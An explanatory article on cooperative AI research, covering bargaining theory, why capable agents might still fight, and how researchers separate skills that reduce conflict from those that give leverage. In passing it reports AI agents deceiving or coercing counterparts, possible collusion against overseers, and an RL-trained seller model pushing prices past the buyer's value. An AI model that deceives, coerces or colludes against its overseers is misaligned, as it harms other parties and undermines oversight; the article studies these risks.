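# Differentially beneficial cooperative capabilities in AI systems

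## Background: bargaining, conflict and power between AI agents

A cooperative capability is a skill that helps agents reach outcomes that are better for all of them. It is differentially beneficial if it makes conflict between agents much rarer or much less destructive, but does comparatively little to help its owner extract more from everyone else. The idea is part of research on AI systems that act for different people and organisations and have to deal with one another. Most of its vocabulary comes from economics and the study of war.

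Here, an AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision, and its principal is the person, firm or government it acts for. Agents with different principals have begun to bargain. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) reports that they already negotiate supplier contracts, and that companies are still working out how much authority to give them. *Project Deal* describes an experiment by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. For a week, Anthropic ran a classified-ads market in its San Francisco office in which Claude acted for employees on both sides of each sale. According to ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI‑agent marketplace*, 69 employees took part, each with $100 in gift cards, and Claude interviewed them beforehand about what they would sell, what they wanted to buy, their target prices and their preferred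 negotiating style.

### What two bargainers have at stake

Suppose a seller's agent and a buyer's agent haggle over a used bicycle. The seller has another offer of $100, and the buyer can get an equally good bicycle elsewhere for $160. A party's disagreement payoff is what it gets if bargaining fails, which for the seller is the $100 from the other offer. Any price between $100 and $160 leaves both better off than walking away, so a sale at $130 is a Pareto improvement on no sale, meaning it makes at least one party better off and none worse off. But every extra dollar for the seller is a dollar less for the buyer, so raising the price from $130 to $140 is not a Pareto improvement.

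Game theorists call this a mixed-motive setting. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Mixed Motive Settings*, course material from a charity that funds research in the field, places it between fully cooperative settings, where whatever is good for one agent is equally good for the others, and fully competitive ones, where one agent's gain is always bad for the rest. Most dealings between people fall in the middle. The course argues that building agents that are simply friendly won't avoid the difficulty, because there is money in agents that are also strategic and hard to exploit, so somebody will build those.

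Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, define conflict as any Pareto-inefficient outcome in a mixed-motive setting. This is much broader than the everyday meaning. It covers wars and lawsuits, but also an overfished lake or a sale that falls through when both buyer and seller would have gained from it. They also point out that aligning each agent with its own user does not prevent conflict if the users' interests diverge.

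The formal theory starts with *The Bargaining Problem*, in which Nash (1950) asked how much two people should expect to gain when they can collaborate in several ways. Nash measured each party's gain relative to its disagreement payoff and set conditions for a solution. The two must not settle on an agreement if another would be better for both. Their choice must stay the same if options they would not have chosen are removed. If their positions are symmetric, their gains must be equal. The only agreement that meets all the conditions is the one that maximises the product of the two gains. When the parties can pay each other in money, and value it in proportion to the amount, they split the profit equally, so the bicycle sells for $130.

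This result depends heavily on the disagreement payoffs, which are a main source of leverage, a party's power to obtain a larger share. If the seller finds a rival offer of $120, Nash's price rises to $140. It also rises to $140 if the seller's agent spoils the buyer's alternative, so that the next bicycle costs $180. Nash's 1950 paper excludes this second manoeuvre, and threats in general, by assuming that neither party can affect the other's well-being without consent. It also assumes that the bargainers know each other's preferences fully and are "equal in bargaining skill". These idealisations are reasonable for a first theory, but they leave out nearly everything that makes bargaining between AI agents worrying, since real agents bluff, threaten and differ in skill.

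### Capability and propensity

An agent's capabilities are what it can do, and its propensities are what it tends to do. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* illustrates the difference with deception: an agent may be able to deceive but rarely do it. The Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities* classifies spite, vengefulness and attachment to a particular idea of fairness as propensities. The ability to make a credible commitment, a promise or threat that others have good reason to believe the agent will carry out, is a capability. Whether the agent uses that ability for promises or for threats depends on its propensities.

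The two are easy to confuse in a single negotiation. An agent that concedes may be generous, or it may lack the strategic skill to see that it could have held out. The Cooperative AI Foundation warns that cooperation caused by strategic incompetence could give false reassurance about later, more capable systems. Much of present models' good behaviour also comes from training for helpfulness and harmlessness, and agents trained for other purposes may not behave the same way.

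### Why capable agents might still fight

Even very capable agents may fail to reach a deal that would leave both better off. Political scientists have studied the same problem between states, because war destroys things that both sides could have kept. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, illustrates the problem with a small example. Two sides dispute $100. Either can start a war that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is then worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each side, so any split that gives both more than $30 is better for both than fighting. In general, if side A would win with probability *p*, and war costs the two sides *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> as fractions of the stake, both sides do better than war under any division that gives A between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. (This assumes that both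 sides are neutral about risk; dislike of risk usually widens the range.) An explanation of war between rational parties therefore has to include what kept them from a bargain inside that range, as well as the reasons each had for fighting.

One of Fearon's answers is private information together with an incentive to misrepresent it. If both sides felt certain of victory, each would insist on at least $80 of the $100, and no split would satisfy both. Rational parties with the same evidence should agree on the odds, so this disagreement must come from something one of them knows and the other doesn't. Simply telling the other side wouldn't resolve it, because a side that gains from looking strong would claim to be strong in any case, and its opponent knows this. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) describes the resulting choice as a trade-off between risk and return. A party that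 offers more is more likely to have its offer accepted, but it keeps less. The best offer usually carries some chance of rejection, so war can follow even when the offer was sensible at the time.

Bargaining between software agents can fail even when neither bluffs. Xie (2026), in *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents*, models a seller's agent and a buyer's agent that apply the same nominal rule for sharing the surplus, each using its own estimate of what the product is worth to the buyer. Because the estimates differ, the agents make incompatible demands and no trade takes place. Verification can make the trade possible in this model only if it covers the point in dispute, so proof that the seller's agent followed its rule is of little use when the parties disagree about the estimate it used.

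Fearon's other main explanation for war is a commitment problem, in which both sides would prefer some deal to war, but one side would later have reason to break it. The standard case is a shift in power. A declining side would keep the peace if its rising rival could promise not to exploit its future strength. The rival cannot bind itself, so the declining side attacks before its odds worsen. Powell's condition for this uses Δ, the coming increase in the rising side's chance of winning, and *d*, the fraction of the prize that war destroys. If the sides care enough about the future, the declining side fights whenever Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*. If war destroys a fifth of the prize, an increase of more than 25 percentage points is enough.

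Every actor in Powell's model has complete information, which suggests a limit to what better disclosure can achieve. Powell doubts that a lack of information explains some important wars. By 1939, for example, Britain had become more certain of what Hitler wanted and therefore more certain that it would not concede it, so learning more about its opponent brought war closer.

Fearon also allowed, with evident reluctance, that war could result from indivisible stakes, such as a throne that two princes both claim. But parties can usually add money or other issues to the bargain, take turns, or draw lots. Fearon notes that Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts. Powell goes further and denies that indivisibility is a separate explanation. War over an indivisible territory is itself a lottery. Side A gets the territory with probability *p*, side B gets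 it with probability 1 − *p*, and fighting destroys a fraction *d* of its value, so the sides expect *p*(1 − *d*) and (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). A plain draw with the same odds would give them *p* and 1 − *p*, which is better for both. The obstacle is that the loser of the draw may reject the result and fight. Powell compares this with arbitration, which saves two litigants the cost of a trial only if it binds them. The argument seems right as long as the sides agree on the odds. If they disagree, the problem is again private information. AI might supply the draw, since a research agenda of the Effective Altruism Foundation describes a hypothetical war simulator that both sides trust.

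AI agents could have advantages over states on the remaining two problems, information and commitment. Clifton suggests in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* that artificial general intelligences (AIs with roughly human breadth of ability) might let a counterpart inspect copies of them, or might jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. Clifton also gives reasons for doubt. Building inspectable successors takes time, and an agent in a race may not risk the delay. Agents may be able to start a destructive conflict before they can inspect an opponent's inner workings. Some systems may also be too complex for anyone to verify what they would fight over. Partial progress could even hurt, because an agent whose threats are somewhat more credible may threaten more often.

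The outlook is probably worse for conflicts between AI and people. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein argues that both kinds of failure are especially likely in these conflicts, partly because people find it hard to measure AI capabilities and interpret the systems' internal reasoning.

### Causes that better disclosure and commitment leave in place

Two agents that can prove anything about themselves and bind themselves to anything may still fight through miscoordination. For example, each might judge that the other would probably settle for 40 per cent, commit to accepting no less than 60, and carry out that commitment. Greater power to commit does not help, because the commitments stop either agent from lowering its demand. Clifton points out that an agent must sometimes commit before it knows what others have committed to, and that the advantage of moving early may tempt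 agents into a commitment race. Conditional commitments, such as a promise to switch to another bargaining procedure if the original demands clash, can reduce the problem.

In a footnote, Powell considered coordination failure a weak answer to the puzzle of war without a theory of why rational parties would settle into a pattern that is bad for both. This objection has force against patterns that both sides can foresee. Clifton's case differs because the agents guess wrongly about each other, which rationality alone does not rule out.

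Hammond and colleagues produced a simple example with driving software. They use "miscoordination" only for agents with the same goal, which is narrower than Clifton's use. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, to yield to the right for emergency vehicles, as in the United States, and another to yield to the left, as in India. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. The sample is small and the model is old, and a brief exchange between the drivers would have fixed the problem if they had time for one. Communication helps less when each convention favours the agent that holds it, as is usual in bargaining.

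The other cause that remains is a taste for conflict, or at least too little distaste for it. Spite is the clearest example. Suppose that in Fearon's dispute each side feels every dollar the other holds as a 50-cent loss. The least each would accept then rises from $30 to about $43, and the range of acceptable splits shrinks from $40 wide to about $13. If each felt it as a full dollar's loss, only the even split would be left, and it would be no better than war for either side. Full disclosure would not widen the range. Clifton thinks the extreme cases unlikely, but milder versions make every other cause of conflict more dangerous, and training could produce them by accident. For example, an environment that rewards agents for doing better than their opponents gives them a reason to accept a loss if the opponent loses more. This is a problem of propensity, and an agent can have it however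 skilled it is at bargaining.

### Skills that serve both agreement and advantage

Anthropic's office market shows why bargaining skill is hard to judge. Some employees had Opus as their agent, and others had Haiku, a weaker Claude model. VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment* reports that Opus agents completed about two more deals on average. Opus also earned its sellers $2.68 more per item and saved its buyers $2.45, in a market where the average sale was a little over $20. An extra deal that both principals welcome benefits both, but a better price for one side is an equal loss for the other. The participants who did worse did not clearly notice. This was a pilot in a single office, and its averages cannot separate skill at finding trades from skill at pressing for a price. Anthropic has evidently thought about the second skill, since Loupia's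 *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* (2026) reports that it has been asking law firms how they defend a client without crushing the other side.

The Cooperative AI Foundation observes, in describing its mission, that an agent that understands others well can find agreements they would welcome but can also deceive them. Similarly, an agent that can commit itself to a fair agreement can also commit itself to a coercive threat. Even in the bicycle sale, a seller's agent that understands the buyer well enough to know that $130 would be acceptable may well also know that the buyer would have paid nearly $160.

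## How cooperative-AI researchers draw the distinction

Cooperative-AI researchers recognized early that the same skill can help an AI system reach agreement with others or gain an advantage over them. Since 2019, they have proposed several ways to identify the skills worth advancing. The later proposals use the phrase "differential progress" to mean advancing beneficial capabilities faster than harmful or dual-use ones. A dual-use capability serves both cooperation and harmful ends such as deception or coercion. The proposals separate beneficial capabilities from the rest in four different ways, so a skill that looks good under one can look bad under another.

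### Cooperation and coercion

Much of *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton 2020), the research agenda with the trusted war simulator, concerns ways for AI systems to make their commitments credible. Clifton asks whether progress on this might make threats more effective and more likely. The agenda first appeared online in instalments in December 2019.

A small game from the same agenda illustrates the danger. A threatener demands something from a target. If the target gives in, it loses 5 and the threatener gains 5. If the target refuses and the threatener carries out the threat, the target loses 10 and the threatener loses 2. If there is no threat, both get 0. A target that expects the threatener to act rationally can safely refuse, because the threatener would then lose 2 and gain nothing by carrying out the threat. A threatener that foresees this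 has no reason to make the threat. But if the threatener can commit beforehand to carrying it out, the target has to choose between losing 5 and losing 10, so it gives in.

When the target gives in, it hands the threatener 5 units and nothing is lost overall. Under the definition Hammond and colleagues use, this is not conflict, because no other outcome would be better for both sides. If the target refuses anyway, perhaps because it has also committed itself, the two sides together lose 12 units. A better ability to commit can therefore increase the threatener's leverage, the losses from conflict, or both.

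Enforceable contracts seem to have brought large gains from trade, so Clifton does not conclude that commitment is harmful on balance, and instead asks which features of credibility lead to good outcomes. One hint comes from the law, which enforces contracts but does not usually let people arrange to be locked up if they fail to carry out a threat. Transparency also has mixed effects. It may let a country notice that its rival is building a doomsday device, but it can also make a dangerous commitment effective. In the game of Chicken, where two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses, throwing out the steering wheel helps a driver only if the other driver can see it.

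In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) extended the question from commitment to cooperative skills in general. They define coercion as trying to get something from another party through threats or force, and find coercive uses for each of the main cooperative skills, which include understanding, communication and commitment. For example, an agent that has learned to send messages others take as honest can also use them to mislead. Even knowing how to design institutions could help someone secure obedience. They then ask which capabilities are disproportionately useful for Pareto-improving cooperation rather than coercion.

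Dafoe and colleagues offer tentative candidates for differentially beneficial capabilities. One is skill at cheap talk, non-binding messages that take no resources to send, because an agent can ignore the channel if listening does not benefit it. Others are tools that favour honest disclosure, such as trusted mediators, reputation systems and hardware that can verify what an agent observed. They also suggest, with a question mark, that joint commitments, such as legal contracts, may favour cooperation more than commitments an agent makes alone. The case for contracts seems stronger than the case for cheap talk, because a contract needs the other side's signature, while an agent can only stop listening to a deceiver once it notices that listening has harmed it.

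Dafoe and colleagues themselves point out a weakness in the contrast with coercion. Punishment often sustains cooperation, and a legal contract works partly because each side accepts a penalty if it breaks the terms. Rejecting every skill useful for threats would mean rejecting some that help sustain agreements.

### Social welfare in many environments

The phrase "differential progress on cooperative intelligence" comes from a seminar that Clifton and Sammy Martin, then a doctoral student at King's College London, gave in March 2022. According to the abstract in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Differential Progress in Cooperative AI* (2022), they observed that skills that help an agent succeed among other agents can reduce social welfare, roughly how well everyone does overall. They argued that the Foundation should concentrate on skills that robustly raise social welfare rather than on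 dangerously dual-use ones. They also said that nobody can know whether such progress is happening without a rigorous way to define and measure it, and called their own work on this early-stage.

The Cooperative AI Foundation, which started with a $15 million philanthropic commitment, made the idea part of its funding policy. It says it wants significant progress on capabilities that increase social welfare "in a wide range of environments", relative to progress on capabilities useful for deceiving, manipulating or disempowering others. It adds that researchers have yet to define cooperative intelligence fully.

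Dafoe and colleagues ask what a skill is useful for, while this policy is based on the skill's results, which depend on which environments one counts. Clifton's agenda also includes the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two agents lose 1 each if both cooperate and 2 each if both defect, but each does better by defecting whatever the other does. If both can bind themselves to cooperate on condition that the other does the same, their joint result improves by 2. If agents meet this game and the threat game equally often, and the payoffs are taken at face value, the ability to commit adds 2 in every Prisoner's Dilemma and subtracts 12 whenever a target refuses a threat. It therefore raises total welfare if targets refuse fewer than one threat in six, and lowers it if they refuse more.

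If every target gives in, the ability to commit looks entirely beneficial by this measure, even though each target loses 5. A simple total doesn't change when one party gains what another loses. In the bicycle sale from the previous section, the seller and the buyer gain $60 between them whether the price is $130 or $140. Nash multiplied the gains instead, which gives 30 × 30 = 900 for the even split at $130 and 40 × 20 = 800 at $140. Whether skill at pressing for a better price reduces social welfare therefore depends partly on the formula. The Foundation avoids some of this difficulty by naming the disempowerment of other agents as a harm, but it doesn't specify a formula.

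### Cooperation among all players

*Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach et al., 2023), a project Clifton co-supervised, applies the idea to designing a test. The test is a variant of Diplomacy, a board game about seven European powers, changed so that players can prosper without conquering one another. One of its design criteria is that skilled play should be "differentially globally cooperative", meaning that playing well should require capabilities that promote cooperation among all players more than it requires other capabilities.

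The ordinary game fails this criterion. It has a single winner, so every alliance is against somebody, and a good player is likely to spend much effort deceiving and undermining others. Mukobi and colleagues also state the criterion more exactly, using Nash equilibria, which are sets of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In the equilibria with the highest social welfare, players should make little use of the abilities to betray others and to collude at others' expense. Betrayal is not cooperative at all, while collusion is cooperative among those who join but not globally.

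This criterion applies to environments and sorts skills only indirectly, by what each environment rewards. It is practical for people who train or test agents because they can choose the environment even if they cannot separate the skills inside a model. But a skill rewarded for preventing conflict in one environment may be used to start it in another.

The criterion is also more favourable to punishment than a strict contrast with coercion would be. Mukobi and colleagues analyse a simplified version of their game in which all players do better if they disband their armies early. This arrangement is stable because if any player rearmed to attack, the others would seize that player's territory. They say this better equilibrium requires greater cooperative capability because the players must be able to coordinate their retaliation. A group with that ability could presumably also coordinate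 to extort a single player.

Mukobi and colleagues do not claim to have solved the problem of agreements at others' expense. They leave measuring the difference between cooperation and collusion to future work, and say it remains unclear how to give AI systems cooperative capabilities without enabling them to collude against their overseers.

### Conflict costs and bargaining power

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing catastrophic conflict between AI systems, uses the wording closest to a contrast between conflict costs and leverage. Its *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, April 2026) is about safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), changes to how agents bargain that leave every party at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were. DiGiovanni writes that SPIs "can reduce the costs of conflict without shifting bargaining power".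 One example is an agreement to bargain exactly as before but accept the result of a simulated war if bargaining fails.

DiGiovanni gives a practical reason for not changing bargaining power. If an intervention makes agents demand more, their demands are more likely to clash, so it could cause the conflict it was meant to prevent. If it makes an agent demand less, that agent is open to exploitation. Keeping each party's demands the same avoids both problems. This holds only "all else equal", as DiGiovanni notes, because agents that expect an SPI to make failure less harmful might raise their demands in advance.

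This reasoning applies even if the original distribution of power is unfair. Suppose one agent can demand 80 per cent of a resource because it can credibly threaten to destroy all of it. An SPI might replace the destruction with something milder and leave the demand at 80 per cent. Both parties would be better off, but the coercion would continue. Someone who shares Dafoe and colleagues' worry about undeserved transfers would consider this a partial success at most.

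DiGiovanni also writes of promoting "differential progress on cooperative commitments", which combines the older phrase with the new concern for bargaining power. But the agenda describes a particular family of commitments. Neither it nor any of the other texts sorts capabilities in general by how much they lower conflict costs (the joint value lost when bargaining fails) and how much leverage they give their owner. The general contrast combines the worry that cooperative skills also help their owner extract concessions, from Clifton and from Dafoe and colleagues, with the Foundation's idea of favouring some skills over others and DiGiovanni's pairing of conflict costs with bargaining power.

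### A settlement at a neighbour's expense

The four approaches lead to different verdicts on a skill that lets two agents settle peacefully by passing the cost to somebody else. Suppose two factories dispute which of them must treat a batch of waste, at a cost of $100,000. A court is equally likely to rule either way, and the case would cost each factory $20,000 in fees, so each expects to lose $70,000. Their agents are good at finding settlements, and they agree to let the waste go into the river untreated, which suits both factories. A fishery downstream, which has no agent in the talks, loses $200,000.

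Neither factory threatened anyone or used force, so the skill is not coercive as Dafoe and colleagues use the word. They would still object to the deal, but as a case of harm to those left out of the cooperation, which they treat separately. DiGiovanni's wording also favours the skill, if one extends it from SPIs to skills and applies it to the two bargainers. Their conflict no longer costs them anything, and each gained the same $70,000, so neither gained leverage over the other.

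This is the wrong kind of cooperation by Mukobi and colleagues' standard, because it comes at the expense of someone outside the agreement. That would be true even if the fishery lost only $100,000.

The size of the fishery's loss matters under the Foundation's policy. The factories save $140,000 between them, so total welfare falls by $60,000 if the fishery loses $200,000, but rises by $40,000 if it loses $100,000. Even if the loss is large in this case, a general ability to find settlements could still be robustly good, because the policy concerns a wide range of environments and most settlements may harm no one.

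The disagreement is mostly about whose losses count. Contrasting conflict costs with leverage doesn't settle it, because "leverage over everyone else" may refer only to the other bargainers or may include the fishery. If it includes the fishery, the agents' skill does serious harm that an analysis of the two factories alone would miss. A purely technical definition probably won't resolve this. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Back-fire Risks*, a unit of its introductory course, says there is no clear-cut technical distinction between cooperation and collusion.

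### An open question for the field's main funder

The Cooperative AI Foundation adopted its policy before anyone had shown that differential progress on cooperation was feasible, and it has since funded research on that question. Its *Research Grants 2025* (2025) gave especially high priority to two areas, propensities and cooperation-relevant capabilities. *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities*, the Foundation's description of the second area, invited theoretical and empirical studies of "the extent to which the differential development of beneficial cooperative capabilities is possible". Applicants could assess whether a capability has a net-positive or net-negative effect on cooperation overall, or only in particular settings. The Foundation also asked how differences in capability between agents affect cooperation, which matters because a skill that only one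 side has may work mainly as leverage.

In this call, the Cooperative AI Foundation accepts that many capabilities are dual-use, whereas the wording of the earlier policy contrasted cooperative capabilities with dual-use ones, as if a capability could not be both. The Foundation says it is particularly likely to fund definitions and metrics that separate desirable capabilities, or desirable uses of them, from undesirable ones. This is probably the better approach. According to the Foundation's course, essentially all capabilities that give an agent influence over others are dual-use. If so, researchers would find very few purely cooperative skills, but they could still compare how much a skill helps with cooperation and with harm.

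One resulting grant funds Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, to develop practical measures of coercive capabilities in AI systems and to model the risks at different levels of capability. The grant, worth 639,830 Swedish kronor, was the Cooperative AI Foundation's first early-career grant (Cooperative AI Foundation, 2025). According to the project description, some of these capabilities are also essential for cooperation. Deciding which skills to advance would therefore require a measure of cooperative benefit as well.

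In its course, the Cooperative AI Foundation calls the question of what differential development would look like in cooperative AI important and difficult, and says that it "does not yet have a clear answer". The Foundation explains the general idea with cars and seat belts, since which of them arrives first affects how many people die on the roads. But it may have been hard to see why seat belts mattered before the first accidents, and AI researchers likewise have to choose safety measures for risks that have not yet appeared. In practice, people in the field consider the risks each time they choose a research direction or decide whether to publish. The Foundation advises them to err on the side of caution and consult colleagues who work on safety, because publication is often irreversible.

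Funding priorities have since moved towards whole populations of agents. In 2026 the Foundation joined the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, Google.org and the British research agency ARIA in a funding call offering up to $1 million per project. The research agenda in Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* excludes work aimed mainly at increasing agents' capabilities, "including their general cooperative capabilities", unless the work has a clear safety motivation. It also excludes methods for training more cooperative agents if researchers test them only on individuals or pairs. For example, a skill that helps two factories reach a settlement would need to be tested in a setting that also includes the fishery.

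The 2026 call retains part of the earlier question. Schmidt Sciences and its partners want to know how the strategic capabilities of individual agents, their tendency to cooperate or defect, and their susceptibility to manipulation affect the system as a whole. They also seek methods of commitment that reduce downside risks, such as commitments that depend on each other or that an agent can verifiably revoke. Purely conceptual work is out of scope, so a proposal to clarify the distinction by argument, which the 2025 call would have allowed on its own, would now also need a technical component or a plausible route to one.

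## Conflict costs and leverage in a simple bargaining model

A small bargaining model can measure both how much a skill helps avoid conflict and how much it adds to its owner's power, so that the two can be compared. The model below is an illustration, with made-up numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. It combines the Nash bargaining solution with a fixed risk that talks fail.

### The two measures

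Suppose two parties have to split a deal worth 1 in total. Their disagreement payoffs, *d*<sub>1</sub> and *d*<sub>2</sub>, add up to less than 1, so failure to agree has a conflict cost:

*L* = 1 − *d*<sub>1</sub> − *d*<sub>2</sub>

Talks break down with probability *q*, whatever the parties do. The expected conflict cost is therefore *qL*, and the two parties together can expect 1 − *qL*. In this model, a skill lowers conflict costs if it reduces *qL*, either by making breakdown rarer (lower *q*) or by making it less destructive (lower *L*).

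If talks succeed, the parties split the 1 by the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of their gains. The gains add up to *L* however the parties split the 1, so their product is largest when they are equal, and each party gets its disagreement payoff plus half of *L*. Party 1's share of a deal is therefore

*s*<sub>1</sub> = *d*<sub>1</sub> + *L*/2 = (1 + *d*<sub>1</sub> − *d*<sub>2</sub>)/2

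A skill gives party 1 leverage if it raises *s*<sub>1</sub>.

The Nash solution is a reasonable benchmark for current language models, at least when neither side has private information. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, had five models haggle over cheap groceries such as rice and soap, with the same model playing buyer and seller. When both sides knew the most the buyer would pay and the least the seller would accept, each model's average price differed from an even split by at most 7 per cent of the surplus.

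The breakdown risk *q* is harder to fit into the model, because rational, fully informed bargainers of the kind Nash described would always reach a deal. It therefore has to represent outside accidents, such as a lost message or a misread deadline. *Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen, 2020) reviews economic models in which an outside risk of breakdown gives even infinitely patient parties a reason to settle quickly.

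### Four changes to one bargain

Let both disagreement payoffs start at 0.2 and the risk of breakdown at 0.25. A breakdown then destroys 0.6, so the expected joint payoff is 1 − 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.85. Each party gets half of any deal, so each has an expected payoff of 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.425. The table shows what happens when one thing changes.

| Situation | Party 1's share of a deal | Joint expected payoff | Party 1's expected payoff | Party 2's expected payoff |
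|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.425 | 0.425 |
| Both disagreement payoffs rise to 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Only *d*<sub>1</sub> rises, to 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Only *d*<sub>2</sub> falls, to 0 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| *q* halves, to 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.925 | 0.4625 | 0.4625 |

Raising both disagreement payoffs might represent an agreement to take failed negotiations to an arbitrator who charges less than a court. Halving *q* might represent clearer communication. Both changes lower the expected conflict cost, leave the shares unchanged and benefit the parties equally.

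Party 1's share rises to 0.6 if its own alternative improves or if party 2's alternative disappears. Similarly, the bicycle seller could get $140 by finding a rival offer or by spoiling the buyer's alternative. Completed deals alone don't show which change occurred, because party 2 gets 0.4 either way. But improving party 1's alternative makes failed talks less harmful and raises the joint payoff to 0.90, while removing party 2's alternative makes them more harmful and lowers the joint payoff to 0.80.

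Party 2 is worse off in both cases. When party 1 finds a better alternative, which involves no coercion, party 2's expected payoff drops from 0.425 to 0.35 even though the joint payoff rises. So a skill can raise total welfare without being a Pareto improvement.

Party 1 could also reach 0.6 by bargaining more skillfully. Nash's symmetry condition assumes both parties are equally skilled, but the model can represent a difference in skill by giving party 1 two-thirds of *L* instead of half. Party 1 then gets 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6, and the joint payoff stays at 0.85. The same gain in leverage can therefore come with lower, higher or unchanged conflict costs.

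Unequal haggling skill also affects who wants failure to be less destructive. With its two-thirds share, party 1 expects 0.50 from the original bargain. If both disagreement payoffs rise to 0.3, party 1 still expects 0.50 because there is less left for it to win by haggling, while party 2's expected payoff rises from 0.35 to 0.40. An even better haggler than party 1 would lose from the change and so have a reason to oppose it.

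### Two coordinates

The conflict cost depends on the sum of the disagreement payoffs, and leverage depends on the difference between them. In a deal, party 1 ends up ahead of party 2 by *d*<sub>1</sub> − *d*<sub>2</sub>. If talks fail, it is ahead by the same amount. Under the Nash solution, the expected payoffs are therefore

party 1: ½(1 − *qL*) + ½(*d*<sub>1</sub> − *d*<sub>2</sub>)

party 2: ½(1 − *qL*) − ½(*d*<sub>1</sub> − *d*<sub>2</sub>)

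A bargaining skill can change the parties' joint payoff, the gap between their payoffs, or both. Bargaining skills therefore don't divide neatly into those that reduce conflict and those that give leverage.

Game theory has a more general version of this separation. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, show that every two-player game is the sum of a competitive game, in which one player gains what the other loses, and a team game, in which both receive the same payoff. In their example, two hot-dog vendors each choose between a beach with 200 customers and an airport with 80. Vendor 1 earns $3 per customer and vendor 2 earns $1, and they split the customers equally if they choose the same place. Without an agreement, both go to the beach and earn $300 and $100. If vendor 2 went to the airport instead, they would earn $680 in total, which is $280 more.

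If the vendors can sign a binding agreement and pay each other, each gets half of the extra $280. Vendor 1 pays vendor 2 $160 to stay away from the beach, which leaves vendor 1 with $440 and vendor 2 with $240. In the decomposition, the team game is worth $340 to each, and the competitive game moves $100 from vendor 2 to vendor 1. According to *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2013), all the major solutions that let the players choose their threats give the same result for two fully informed players with transferable payoffs, so this split does not depend on preferring Nash's theory to its rivals.

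*Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended the original theory to situations with threats. The players first choose what they would do if talks failed, and then apply the bargaining solution to the resulting disagreement payoffs. Because the shares depend only on the difference between these payoffs, a party can gain from making a threat even if carrying it out would hurt that party. Suppose party 1 can reduce party 2's disagreement payoff from 0.2 to zero by giving up half of its own. Party 1's share rises to 0.55 and its expected payoff from 0.425 to 0.4375, although the joint payoff falls to 0.775.

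When *q* is 0.25, party 1 gains from any such threat that would cost it less than 60 cents for each dollar of harm to party 2. When *q* is 0.125, the limit rises to about 78 cents, because party 1 is less likely to have to carry out the threat. So a skill that makes breakdown rarer without at first changing the shares can make destructive threats more attractive.

These figures depend on party 2 believing the threat. Houba and Bolt (1997), in *Strategic bargaining in the variable threat game*, modelled the same kind of bargaining as a series of alternating offers with an external risk of breakdown, and recovered the standard results only by adding further assumptions. The theory seems better supported when the same parties meet repeatedly and can sign contracts. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, find that enforcing threats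 is much less of a problem in that setting.

### When one party has the skill, and when both do

Suppose both parties learn to push the other's disagreement payoff down to 0. Neither then has an advantage, so the shares return to 0.5. But failing to agree now leaves both with nothing, so the expected joint payoff falls to 0.75. Each party expects 0.375, compared with 0.425 if neither had learned the skill.

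Each party still has a reason to use the skill, whatever the other does. If party 2 holds back, party 1 expects 0.50 from using the skill and 0.425 from holding back. If party 2 uses it, party 1 expects 0.375 from using it too and 0.30 from holding back. Both would do better if neither used it, so the parties are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Dafoe and colleagues expect mutual gains in coercive skill largely to cancel out. Here the effects on the parties' shares do cancel, but the extra damage if bargaining fails remains.

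If both parties are skilled at finding alternatives and raise their own disagreement payoffs to 0.4, the shares are again equal, the joint payoff rises to 0.95 and each party expects 0.475. Party 2 therefore loses if only party 1 has this skill but gains if both do. Either skill gives a sole owner the same 0.6 share of a deal, but skill at finding alternatives makes both parties better off when both have it, whereas the other skill makes them both worse off.

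In the office market that Anthropic ran, the average price was $24.18 when the seller's agent used Opus and the buyer's used the weaker Haiku, and $18.63 when both used Opus. This suggests that an equally good opponent largely removes the stronger agent's advantage, though the averages don't adjust for differences in what people sold, which could account for part of the gap. A closer comparison involves one broken folding bicycle, which the same seller sold to the same buyer for $65 with an Opus agent and for $38 with a Haiku agent.

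The evidence that Opus also made trades more likely is weaker. An item was only about seven percentage points more likely to sell when Opus offered it, and the difference was not statistically significant.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues measured the two effects separately. They defined total welfare as the surplus the parties realise by trading, and the seller's advantage as the seller's gain minus the buyer's. They trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, by reinforcement learning, rewarding it with its share of the surplus, or nothing if the talks failed. Training only the buyer lowered prices by about 45 per cent of the surplus in the conditions it had trained for. Training only the seller raised them by 35 or 47 per cent, depending on the training method. With the method that produced the larger increase, the average price exceeded the product's value to the buyer, who would have done better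 not to trade.

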